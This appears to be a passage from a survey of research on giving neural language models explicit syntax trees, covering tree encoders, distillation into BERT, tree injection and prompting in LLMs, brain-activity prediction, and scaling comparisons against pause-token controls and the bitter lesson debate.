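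The networks were trained on short sentences and tested on sentences with up to 12 logical words. When the training sentences had at most six, the three tree encoders reached overall accuracies between 98.4% and 98.9%, and the LSTM reached 94.8%. The LSTM's accuracy also fell faster on sentences longer than those in training. When the training sentences had at most four logical words, its accuracy fell by 10 points on sentences with five, compared with 4.4 points or less for the tree encoders. But the LSTM generalised better after training on sentences of up to six logical words than the best tree encoder did after training on sentences of up to three. More data could thus make up for the missing structure, although the LSTM still trailed when both had the same data. The brackets gave the LSTM the correct structure, so the experiment tested whether it could use that structure without having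 to find it.

### Trees without syntax

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, asked whether the gains of tree encoders came from syntax at all. They trained the same Tree-LSTM on ten tasks, once with trees from a parser and once with each of several kinds of tree that ignore grammar. A balanced tree repeatedly cuts the sentence in half. The others always branch to the left or to the right. All the encoders in the table below first passed the words through an LSTM in both directions. The first two columns show accuracy, and the last two show BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text:

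| Encoder | Relation between two nouns | Inference | English–Chinese translation | Reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM in both directions, no tree | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |
| Parser's trees | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced trees | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching trees | 67.7 | 82.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching trees | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |

The parser's trees beat the plain LSTM on three of these tasks, but the gain must come mostly from the order in which the network combines words rather than from syntax. Replacing an LSTM with a Tree-LSTM changes that order and also gives the network grammatical information. The trees without syntax change only the order, and they did as well as the parser's trees or better.

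Shi and colleagues traced the differences between tree shapes to the distance between each word and the sentence vector. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word is five combinations away from the final vector. In a right-branching tree, the first word is one combination away and the last is 31. Having the first words close to the vector suits a network that generates a sentence from left to right, since a mistake at the start spoils what follows. Shi and colleagues also generated random trees of different depths for three tasks, and the shallower trees did better.

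The control shows only that these encoders did not benefit from a parser's trees on these tasks. An LSTM can learn some syntax from the task itself, which would make the parser's trees redundant, and many of the tasks, such as sorting news by topic, hardly need syntax. The same kind of control gave the opposite result on grammar tests, where Sartran and colleagues' language models scored far worse with left- or right-branching trees than with a parser's.

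### Adding syntax to pretrained models

Pretraining made the question harder to answer, because a model like BERT has already learned a good deal of syntax before anyone adds a tree. Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, added syntax during pretraining through *knowledge distillation*, in which one model is trained to match another's predictions. They trained the teacher, a recurrent neural network grammar, on 3.6 million sentences with parser-made trees, about 3% of BERT's training text. BERT then learned from an equal mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the word that actually appeared.

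The teacher reads from left to right, whereas BERT fills in a missing word from both sides. In *The dogs by the window [blank] the cat*, a left-to-right teacher rightly favours plural verbs, but it gives *bark* a high probability because it has not seen *the cat*. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher that reads backwards, and combined the two:

p(w | left, right) ∝ t(w | left) · r(w | right) / q(w)

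Here t and r are the two teachers' probabilities for the word w, and q(w) is the word's overall frequency. Suppose three verbs are equally frequent and no other word is possible. The forward teacher gives *bark* 0.30, *chase* 0.10 and *chases* 0.01, and the backward teacher gives *bark* 0.001 and the other two 0.20 each. The combined probabilities are then about 90% for *chase*, 9% for *chases* and 1% for *bark*.

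They compared the result with an ordinary BERT trained in the same way. These are the test scores:

| Task | BERT | BERT with distilled syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-structure parsing, news | 95.35 | 95.70 |
| Phrase-structure parsing, other kinds of text | 89.04 | 89.76 |
| Dependency parsing (correct heads) | 96.79 | 96.86 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 86.08 | 86.39 |
| Coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) | 72.71 | 73.69 |
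| Detailed grammatical category of each word | 93.88 | 95.20 |
| GLUE: judging acceptability | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| GLUE: average of seven other tasks | 84.2 | 83.5 |

The gains from a teacher with syntax trees were small in points, but they removed between 2% and 22% of BERT's errors on the first six tasks. An LSTM teacher without trees brought no such gains and mostly made BERT worse, so the improvement came from the teacher's syntax. That improvement did not carry over to GLUE, a collection of mostly classification tasks, except on the task that tests grammar directly.

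Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, instead gave BERT a dependency tree for every sentence while fine-tuning it. A small network passed information between words linked in the tree. They placed this network either after BERT's last layer or inside its attention layers, and ran each model five times. On semantic roles in news text, the version inside the attention layers scored:

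| Source of the trees | Correct heads | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | | 87.5 |
| Stanza, a general-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of news | 92.7% | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | 100% | 91.0 |

A gain of 3.5 points is large for this task, but it disappeared when the trees came from a parser that identified more than 90% of heads correctly. This may be partly because the network in the third row was trained on human-annotated trees and learned to rely on them too heavily. But the network trained on Stanza's trees gained nothing either. Sachan and colleagues infer that BERT already has most of the information a parser provides.

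Human trees may also contain part of the answer. An annotator who decides whether *with the telescope* belongs to *saw* or to *the man* has already worked out part of who did what, and annotators marked the roles in this corpus on top of its syntax trees. The 91.0 is therefore an upper limit that no working system could reach without better parsers. Even human trees did not improve name recognition. When the models used a parser's trees to find relations between people and organisations, the network placed after BERT gained 0.3 points and the one inside its attention layers lost 4.5.

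Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, removed the need for trees at test time. They first fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa as dependency parsers on human-annotated English, which worked well, and then fine-tuned the same networks on other tasks:

| Model | Inference | Inference, shortcut test | Paraphrase | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
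| BERT | 84.1 | 53.3 | 92.4 | 60.7 |
| BERT, parsing first | 84.4 | 56.7 | 91.9 | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa | 88.4 | 67.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, parsing first | 87.7 | 64.5 | 94.9 | 66.5 |

The shortcut test, HANS, is the one test here where syntax should clearly matter, because its sentence pairs mislead models that rely on shared words. Learning to parse raised BERT's score by 3.4 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.9. Glavaš and Vulić then repeated the experiment with a multilingual version of BERT. In one case, the model learned to parse Turkish, then learned a task from English examples and took the test in Turkish. Learning to parse first raised its score on a test of cause and effect from 52.0 to 57.4. Practising filling in missing words in the same Turkish sentences, without any trees, raised it to 56.4, so most of the gain came from reading more Turkish.

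By contrast, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Syntax-BERT* that adding syntax trees to BERT, RoBERTa and T5 consistently improved performance on language understanding tasks. Results may depend on how the tree is added to the network, as they did for Sachan and colleagues.

### Larger models and trees in prompts

More recent tests use models with several billion parameters. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (Gao, Wang and Ding, 2026) adds trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open-weight models from 2024. A parser divides the input into phrases, and the system averages the word vectors in each phrase. Each layer of the model can attend to the phrases at one height of the tree, from small phrases in the low layers to large ones in the high layers. A learned gate between 0 and 1 controls how much this changes the model's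 own vectors, so an unhelpful tree can have little or no effect.

Gao and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained only the added parts, using multiple-choice questions. The fair comparison is with a model that had the same extra training but no trees:

| Model | BLiMP | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen as released | 78.6 | 70.0 | 61.8 |
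| Qwen, extra training | 80.9 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen, extra training with trees | 83.1 | 71.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama as released | 80.0 | 54.1 | 61.8 |
| Llama, extra training | 80.7 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama, extra training with trees | 84.6 | 55.0 | 64.9 |

The trees added two to four points on grammar and 0.5 to 1.6 points on the other two tests. The gains again depended on the quality of the trees. With trees from a smaller version of the parser, Qwen scored 78.3 on BLiMP and 67.3 on MMLU, both lower than without trees, and random trees lowered the scores further, to 74.4 and 64.6.

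There are two reasons to treat the BLiMP gains with caution. Both models start below the 82.8 that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 medium, a far smaller model, so something in the set-up may have lowered their scores. The parser has also read the whole sentence, so the way it groups earlier words can reveal something about later ones, even though the model cannot attend to a phrase until it reaches that phrase's last word.

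The simplest way to give a model a tree is to write it into the prompt. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (2024) tests this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph that records who did what and leaves out word order and articles. The prompt contains the text, its graph and an instruction to use the graph if it helps. In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to syntax trees and logical formulas. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on ten tasks, including paraphrase, translation and sorting news, and averaged the results over the three kinds of structure.

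Adding the raw structure lowered the score in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and task. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the notation was unfamiliar to the models, so they turned each structure into plain sentences. For example, they rewrote a piece of a graph that marks a person as the one who sees as *One person saw something*. These descriptions improved on the plain prompt in all ten tasks for Llama, the weakest model, in eight for GPT-3.5 and in four for GPT-4o-mini. Scores on paraphrase detection rose from 41.6 to 44.8 for Llama but only from 75.8 to 76.5 for GPT-4o-mini.

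This pattern suggests that the descriptions supplied an analysis that a stronger model could produce on its own. The syntax trees came from GPT-4o, a more capable model than any of the three, so the weaker models may also have benefited from its understanding of the sentence. For AMR, though, graphs from a dedicated parser gave nearly the same results. On 70 paraphrase examples, descriptions of faulty graphs lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 6.1 points, while descriptions of corrected graphs raised it by only 1.4.

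Fine-tuning helped more. Llama scored 68.9 on paraphrases after training on text alone. It scored 81.0 after training on an equal mix of examples with and without structures, with the structure also included in the test prompt. *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (2025) reports that AMR graphs in the prompt tend to hurt on short texts and can help on long ones. A graph may save the model some searching in a long dialogue, but it mostly repeats the content of a single sentence.

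All of these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. The benefit was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama, so a stronger model would probably gain even less from a short sentence's syntax tree.

### Predicting brain activity

Language models can also serve as theories of how people understand sentences, and explicit trees have had some success in this role. *Hierarchical syntactic structure in human-like language models* (Wolfman, Dunagan and colleagues, 2024) compared a Transformer Grammar with Transformer-XL, an ordinary Transformer trained only on words. Both had 252 million parameters and trained on the same 40 million words of news.

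The brain data came from 49 people who listened to an English audiobook of *The Little Prince* in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in each small region of the brain. Each model assigned a surprisal to every word in the book. Wolfman and colleagues first predicted the brain signal from simpler properties such as word frequency, word meaning, and the pitch and loudness of the voice. Then they added one model's surprisal and measured how much more of the signal's variation they could explain in held-out data.

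The Transformer Grammar explained more activity than Transformer-XL in the superior temporal gyrus on both sides of the brain, an area long associated with language. Transformer-XL explained more in two smaller areas on the left, the fusiform gyrus and the premotor cortex. Wolfman and colleagues conclude that a model of human comprehension needs hierarchical structure.

The result fits that conclusion but does not establish it. Wolfman and colleagues describe the attention mask as the only difference between the models, but the Transformer Grammar was also trained on brackets, and in Sartran and colleagues' experiments the brackets accounted for most of the gain on the SG suites. The Transformer Grammar also predicted the news text slightly better, with a perplexity of 32.8 against 34.1, and a model that predicts words better may also predict brain activity better for reasons unrelated to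 trees. Its advantage in predicting brain activity was largely in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Wolfman and colleagues take this to mean that structure from earlier in a sentence shapes how people hear the next word.

### Why grammar scores and task scores come apart

Better handling of grammar raises scores less on ordinary tasks than on minimal pairs, because fewer of the questions depend on it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions depend on structure that a model might misread. If trees raise its accuracy on those 50 from 60% to 80%, it gains ten questions, or one point overall. If the trees also lower its accuracy on the other 950 by one point, because of parser errors or lost information about word meaning, it loses nearly all of that gain.

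Tests that isolate structure do show larger effects. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports results for two inference models that received parsed sentences, BERT and a variant called MT-DNN. A model should not infer from *The managers next to the professors performed* that the professors performed. Parsing raised accuracy on such items by 11 points for BERT and 37 for MT-DNN. It helped less with items like *Since the athlete hid the secretaries introduced the president*, where the athlete did not hide the secretaries. Even with parses, BERT was right on only 22% of these and MT-DNN on 17%. The parses also made the models worse on some items that depended on the meaning of particular words.

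Kuncoro and colleagues give a similar explanation for their mixed results. Most GLUE tasks require a single decision about a sentence or pair of sentences, which a model can often reach from word meanings. Finding semantic roles requires marking the exact phrases that fill each role, so an error in the structure directly produces a wrong answer. They also suspect that their teacher model, which was trained on only a small fraction of BERT's text, may have made the student model slightly worse at representing word meanings.

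The tree format can also affect grammar scores and general task scores differently. In Wang and colleagues' largest models, the tree sequence with the best grammar scores did not have the best average on general tasks.

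## Does the advantage of syntax trees last as models grow?

Syntax trees have helped most when models were small and had little training text. Wang and colleagues point out that most earlier syntactic language models had at most 300 million parameters and trained on at most 15 billion tokens. Their October 2026 study goes up to a billion parameters and about 100 billion words and word pieces. It also controls for the extra computation that brackets require, which most earlier experiments did not.

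### Twelve ways to train on a tree

Wang and colleagues began with models of 100 million parameters trained on BBC news. They compared twelve configurations, each of which combines a way of writing the training text with a kind of attention. Seven use ordinary attention and differ only in how they write a sentence:

```
Words only:                Cats chase mice
Tree:                      (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)
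Closing brackets doubled:  (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)
Closing brackets tripled:  (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) VP) S) S) S)
No opening brackets:       Cats chase mice VP) S)
Closing brackets merged:   (S Cats (VP chase mice )
Brackets shuffled:         (S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice
```

The other five combine the doubled brackets with special attention masks. One is the Transformer Grammar. Two looser versions leave the words of a completed phrase accessible, and one of these also lets later tokens attend to the second copy of each closing bracket. The last two are hybrids, in which half of the attention heads use the Transformer Grammar's mask and the other half use either ordinary attention or one of the looser masks.

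The table gives the results for all twelve, with ROUGE scores for summaries of BBC articles in the last column:

| Training text | Attention | BLiMP | SG score | Perplexity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | Ordinary | 70.77 | 69.80 | 15.37 | 22.02 |
| Tree | Ordinary | 80.95 | 81.40 | 14.74 | 22.84 |
| Closing brackets doubled | Ordinary | 81.46 | 79.47 | 14.71 | 23.03 |
| Closing brackets tripled | Ordinary | 83.42 | 81.57 | 14.80 | 22.43 |
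| No opening brackets | Ordinary | 81.00 | 85.38 | 15.08 | 22.41 |
| Closing brackets merged | Ordinary | 81.40 | 78.27 | 14.75 | 22.70 |
| Brackets shuffled | Ordinary | 67.77 | 76.56 | 17.85 | 21.56 |
| Closing brackets doubled | Transformer Grammar | 83.28 | 79.19 | 16.41 | 20.15 |
| Closing brackets doubled | Looser mask | 81.78 | 78.62 | 14.66 | 21.91 |
| Closing brackets doubled | Looser mask, second copies visible | 83.63 | 78.68 | 14.70 | 22.12 |
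| Closing brackets doubled | Half Transformer Grammar, half ordinary | 82.75 | 78.84 | 14.48 | 22.16 |
| Closing brackets doubled | Half Transformer Grammar, half looser mask | 83.14 | 75.77 | 14.57 | 21.87 |

Every model trained on intact trees beat the words-only model on both grammar tests, by 10 to 13 points on BLiMP and 6 to 16 on the SG suites. Special attention masks added little. The tree-trained model with ordinary attention had the best SG score and the best summaries, and with tripled brackets it came within 0.2 points of the best BLiMP score. A special mask clearly did better only on perplexity, in the hybrid that mixed it with ordinary attention. The full Transformer Grammar wrote worse summaries than the words-only model.

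Wang and colleagues offer three explanations for why trees help a Transformer that is free to ignore them. The trees may provide extra supervision, as Sartran and colleagues had suggested. The closing brackets may give the model places to store a summary of the phrase, or they may provide extra computation where phrases end, which is where the model needs it. The good scores with tripled closing brackets fit both bracket explanations, and the study did not examine the models' internal vectors to tell them apart.

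### Structure or extra computation

Brackets also give the model more computation per word, which could help even if they meant nothing. Wang and colleagues used two controls to separate this effect from the benefit of syntactic structure.

The model with shuffled brackets was trained with the same brackets as the tree model, but scattered at random among the words. It scored three points below the words-only model on BLiMP but almost seven points above it on the SG suites, which is more than half of the gain from real trees. This control is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues trained the model on text with brackets and tested it on plain text. The mismatch may have lowered its BLiMP score and probably contributed to its poor perplexity.

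Pause tokens make a cleaner control. Following Goyal and colleagues (2024), Wang and colleagues inserted one or two copies of a meaningless extra token after every word:

```
Cats PAUSE chase PAUSE mice
```

Adding one pause per word doubles the length of the text, and adding two triples it. Trees make the text about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times with doubled closing brackets, so the lengths match only approximately. In the news experiments, the tree model processed 23% more positions than the model with one pause per word, and the model with doubled brackets processed 6% more than the model with two pauses.

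Wang and colleagues trained the plain tree and the pause models at three sizes:

| | 100M parameters | 500M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | BBC news | BBC news | Educational web pages |
| Amount, in tokens without brackets | 10 billion, with many repeats | 0.8 billion | about 100 billion |
| BLiMP, words only | 70.77 | 72.31 | 79.65 |
| BLiMP, one pause per word | 70.85 | 70.85 | 80.83 |
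| BLiMP, tree | 80.95 | 82.76 | 81.79 |
| SG score, words only | 69.80 | 80.88 | 88.01 |
| SG score, one pause per word | 75.11 | 79.00 | 86.54 |
| SG score, tree | 81.40 | 83.43 | 89.95 |

For models with 100 million parameters, adding a pause after each word did not improve BLiMP scores, so the ten-point gain from trees must have come from their structure. On the SG suites, the pause raised scores by 5.3 points and trees raised them by 11.6, so extra computation may explain nearly half of the gain from trees.

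With a billion parameters, the tree raised the BLiMP score by only 2.1 points, and a pause token alone raised it by 1.2. On the SG suites, the tree raised the score by 1.9 points, while pause tokens lowered it. Structure therefore still helps at this size, but the benefit is a small fraction of what it was in smaller models.

### Why the gap closed

The tree models' BLiMP scores hardly changed from one size to the next. The gap closed because the words-only model improved by seven points between the second size and the third. At 500 million parameters, five times the size of the smallest model, the gap was still more than ten points. This suggests that the words-only model caught up mainly because it trained on much more, and more varied, text. The study cannot confirm this because the last step also changed the model's size.

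The same numbers are good evidence that trees reduce the need for data. The tree model, with 500 million parameters, scored 82.76 on BLiMP after training on 0.8 billion tokens. The words-only model, with a billion parameters and about 125 times as much text, scored 79.65. But the words-only model did better on the SG suites, with 88.01 against 83.43, so trees did not fully make up for having less text.

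*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) suggests another reason for a shrinking advantage. It reports that small models are highly sensitive to disrupted syntax, while the perplexity of models with billions of parameters stays stable across several "impossible" languages. It attributes this difference to a shift from relying on syntactic features to relying on meaning. If that is right, a large model would have less use for an explicit tree when it predicts the next word. But stable perplexity might also mean that a large model learns the altered rules well, because perplexity does not show how a model arrives at its predictions.

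The SG suites also show which errors remain at a billion parameters. The suites fall into six groups. The tree model scored 100% on two of them, but the words-only model scored 94.74% and 98.91% on the same two, so there was little to gain. The words-only model was weakest on licensing, such as the use of *ever*, and on long-distance dependencies. The tree model scored higher on licensing (78.20% compared with 74.81%) but lower on long-distance dependencies (77.52% compared with 78.44%).

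Accuracy on agreement, the classic example of a rule that needs phrases, was slightly lower with trees. The words-only model gave 50 correct answers out of 57 (87.72%), the tree model 49 (85.96%), and the model with doubled closing brackets 46 (80.70%). These differences are probably too small to mean anything.

### General tasks at a billion parameters

Wang and colleagues also tested the billion-parameter models on eleven multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. They gave each model a few solved examples in the prompt and did no further training. The table shows the average and the two tasks that influenced the comparison most:

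| Model | Average of 11 tasks | HellaSwag | BoolQ | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53.20 | 61.53 | 58.65 | 52.66 |
| Tree | 53.56 | 54.10 | 63.85 | 52.53 |
| Tree, closing brackets doubled | 55.88 | 63.51 | 67.55 | 54.71 |
| One pause per word | 55.17 | 63.05 | 65.41 | 54.14 |
| Two pauses per word | 55.80 | 64.45 | 63.39 | 55.04 |

The best tree model beat the words-only model by 2.7 points, but a model given two meaningless pauses per word did almost as well. The plain tree model had the highest grammar scores, but it was barely better than the words-only model on average and much worse on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description.

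Wang and colleagues checked whether the differences could be chance by comparing the models on repeated random samples of the test questions. The tree model with doubled brackets was reliably better than the words-only model on five of the eleven tasks. It was reliably better than the model with two pauses only on BoolQ, and reliably worse only on HellaSwag.

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. About 62% of the answers are yes, so a model that always answered yes would have beaten the words-only model and come close to the one with two pauses. A model's score on BoolQ may therefore depend a good deal on how often it answers yes. Without BoolQ, the model with two pauses has the best average.

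Syntax trees kept a small advantage on grammar, but on general tasks they gave no detectable benefit beyond that of extra computation. By contrast, Yamaguchi and colleagues had found that artificial brackets helped on general tasks but not reliably on grammar.

### How far to trust the comparison

The three model sizes also differ in their training data and settings. The 100-million-parameter models processed 10 billion tokens, but only about 1.2 billion tokens of distinct text, because the same article could appear up to 64 times. Wang and colleagues removed the duplicates before training the 500-million-parameter models and used a different corpus for the largest ones. The number of training steps also varied between models, as did the learning rate and batch size, which a formula set according to the length of the text with its brackets or pauses.

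Choices such as whether to remove duplicates from the training data can affect scores more than the trees do. When Wang and colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models on the original collection with its duplicates, the tree model scored 63.13 on SG, eight points below the words-only model's 71.11, though it led by 11 points on BLiMP. On the cleaned collection, the trees raised the SG score by 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues trained each billion-parameter model only once, so a two-point difference between two of them could easily come from variation between training runs.

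None of the billion-parameter models scored as high on BLiMP as GPT-2 medium did in Huang and colleagues' tests, even though GPT-2 medium has about a third as many parameters. A better-trained words-only model might therefore have closed the remaining gap.

Another complication is that an automatic parser helped the tree models during some of the tests. On the eleven general tasks, Wang and colleagues parsed every prompt and answer option and gave the parses to the tree models, while the words-only and pause models received only the text. Because the parser reads the whole answer option first, its parse can reveal what kind of phrase comes next.

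Suppose one answer option starts with *quickly*, and the parser places an opening bracket for an adverb phrase before it. If the model gives that bracket a probability of 0.05 and then gives *quickly* a probability of 0.3, the probability of both is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Wang and colleagues' main score leaves out the brackets and counts only the 0.3, so the model gets credit for predicting a word that the parser's bracket has already partly revealed.

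The parser's help does not necessarily favour the right answer, because the parser also supplies brackets for the wrong ones. On eight of the tasks, Wang and colleagues checked how much the scoring rule mattered. Counting the brackets lowered the plain tree model's average from 53.68 to 51.52, but the model with doubled brackets fell only from 54.70 to 54.08. The scoring rule therefore probably explains little of the best tree model's lead. But the model is given the parser's trees as context under both scoring rules, so the check does not show how it would do with trees it produced itself.

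On BLiMP, the parser chooses which trees count towards each sentence's probability. If it misses the most probable trees for the ungrammatical sentence, that sentence's total will be too low, which makes the test easier to pass. The SG suites avoid this problem because the model searches for its own partial trees as it reads. At a billion parameters, the gain on these suites was about as small as on BLiMP.

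Wang and colleagues did not measure how parser errors affected the models. Their parser was trained on news, so it suits the BBC articles better than a varied collection of web pages, and its errors may have held back the largest tree models most. They studied only English, which has better parsers than almost any other language. In a language with freer word order, the benefit of syntax trees could be larger or smaller.

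### What the trees cost

The corpus has to be parsed before training. At an average of 20 tokens per sentence, 100 billion tokens make five billion sentences. A parser that handled 1,000 sentences a second on one graphics processor would need about 1,400 hours, or 58 days. That is a lot for a small research group, but parsing would still take much less processor time than training. The billion-parameter models took 385 hours to train on 64 processors, or about 24,600 processor-hours.

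The longer sequences take more compute to process. Brackets expanded the 100 billion tokens of web text to about 233 billion, and doubling the closing brackets adds more. Each sequence also fits less text. Within the study's limit of 2,048 tokens per sequence, a model could read about 840 words and word pieces along with their tree, or about 640 with doubled closing brackets, while a words-only model could read 2,048.

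A developer with that much computing power could instead train a words-only model on more text, or train a larger one. The study doesn't compare trees with either option. Its pause tokens show how much of the gain comes from longer sequences, but few developers would use their computing power that way. Trees make the most sense when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful.

Special attention masks would also slow training. In an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' software, the masks cut the training speed of the 100-million-parameter models from about 62,000 tokens a second to 38,000. The hybrids were about 18 times slower than ordinary attention.

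### The bitter lesson

The words-only model's progress fits an old pattern in artificial intelligence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computing power have always beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method using more computation overtakes theirs.

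The examples include chess and Go, where programs based on large-scale search defeated those based on expert knowledge. Another is speech recognition, where statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The idea was familiar in that field. In a talk, Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek as saying that the recogniser improved with every linguist he fired.

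Trees fit part of this pattern. They helped the small models a great deal, but the BLiMP scores of models trained with trees then levelled off at a little over 80, and the words-only model nearly caught up. Sutton also warns that built-in knowledge can hold a system back, and the Transformer Grammar's poor summaries are an example. The tree sequences with ordinary attention did less harm, except for the plain tree's result on HellaSwag. They let the model learn how to use the structure, so they are a milder case of what Sutton opposes.

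In *The Bittersweet Lesson*, Hill (2024) suggests why a bias drawn from linguistics might become unnecessary. Most words depend on a word one or two places away. Recurrent networks are biased towards such short links and Transformers are not, yet Transformers do better. Hill argues that a pattern obvious enough for an expert to find in the data is also easy for a good general model to learn, while a bias towards common cases may make rare ones harder to learn.

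Syntax trees fit this argument only in part. They were designed for cases where related words are far apart, so they should help with the rare sentences that a bias towards short links would handle badly. Hill also expects domain-specific biases to remain useful as long as data and computing power are limited. The results at 500 million parameters, from a model trained on less than a billion tokens, are a good example.

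### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he pointed out that people had designed the networks then best at labelling images to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Learning this from examples would have required far more computation. Brooks also noted that people may need only a handful of examples where a network needs billions, and that a fair comparison has to count all the resources used, including the human work that goes into training data.

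A corpus of about a million annotated words, together with a parser trained on it, can greatly reduce the amount of text a model needs. But when text is plentiful, the extra computation needed to process two or three times as many tokens may outweigh that saving.

The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes researchers who found that some physics problems are nearly hopeless for a network without built-in symmetries, and that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express. Our knowledge of grammar lies somewhere between these two cases. A physical symmetry is exact and can be written as an equation, but linguists disagree about many syntax trees, parsers make mistakes, and people often write fragments that no grammar covers well.

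Rogers questions whether language models are an example of Sutton's lesson. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay in the ICLR Blogposts series, argues that programs for chess or Go can generate their own data by playing, but language models need text that people have written, and that scaling them up has made them more dependent on human knowledge. Sutton expressed a similar doubt in a 2025 interview, saying that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

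That knowledge includes grammar, since nearly every sentence that people write follows grammatical rules. This weakens the idea that a words-only model discovers grammar by computation alone, though it does not show that a model needs explicit trees. It also weakens Sutton's argument where there is little text, as in Wolof or Coptic, because falling computing costs do not produce more writing in those languages.

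Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2024) base part of their argument in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* on low-resource languages. They cite studies in which linguistic features or dictionaries improved models for such languages. They also discuss an experiment where large language models used a linguist's grammar book to learn to translate a language. Even the largest model did considerably worse than a linguist who had read the same book and had no prior knowledge of the language.

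Opitz and colleagues also argue that linguistics helps researchers understand what models do. They need terms such as *subject* and *clause* to describe a model's behaviour, and test sets such as BLiMP to find the parts of the network responsible. This is a good argument for using linguistics to study models, but not for putting trees inside them, since all these methods work on models trained only on words.

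When a model writes out its trees, anyone can read its analysis of a sentence. If it analyses *She saw the man with the telescope* incorrectly, the brackets show the error. But a model that uses ordinary attention over a tree sequence does not have to use the brackets when it chooses its next word, so they may not explain its choice. The Transformer Grammar does have to use them, but its summaries are worse as a result.

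### What current models use

No current frontier model is publicly known to use explicit syntax trees or a component designed to build them. Opitz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, large language models had no direct bias about grammar. They also found no linguistic bias in the published training procedure of Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024. Parts of that training did target program code, which is full of explicitly marked nesting. The developers of the leading closed models publish too little about their designs for outsiders to rule out syntactic components.

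Code does not seem to make other structured training redundant. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared text collections with different amounts of code and mathematics, and found that training first on brackets helped at least as much with 13 times as much mathematical data. The gains disappeared only when they removed web text. The gains were not in grammar, so the comparison does not show whether models learn anything about English phrases from code.

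Models with downloadable weights are easier to check. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, updated in April 2026, Raschka finds them structurally similar to GPT-2 even after seven years. Raschka highlights changes in how the models encode word positions and compute attention, and in which activation functions they use.

Later releases have continued in this direction. According to *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, keeps 69 of its predecessor's attention layers and replaces the other 24, which were of a different kind, with a sparse design in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. Such designs reduce the computation needed to process long texts, whereas adding syntax trees makes every text longer.
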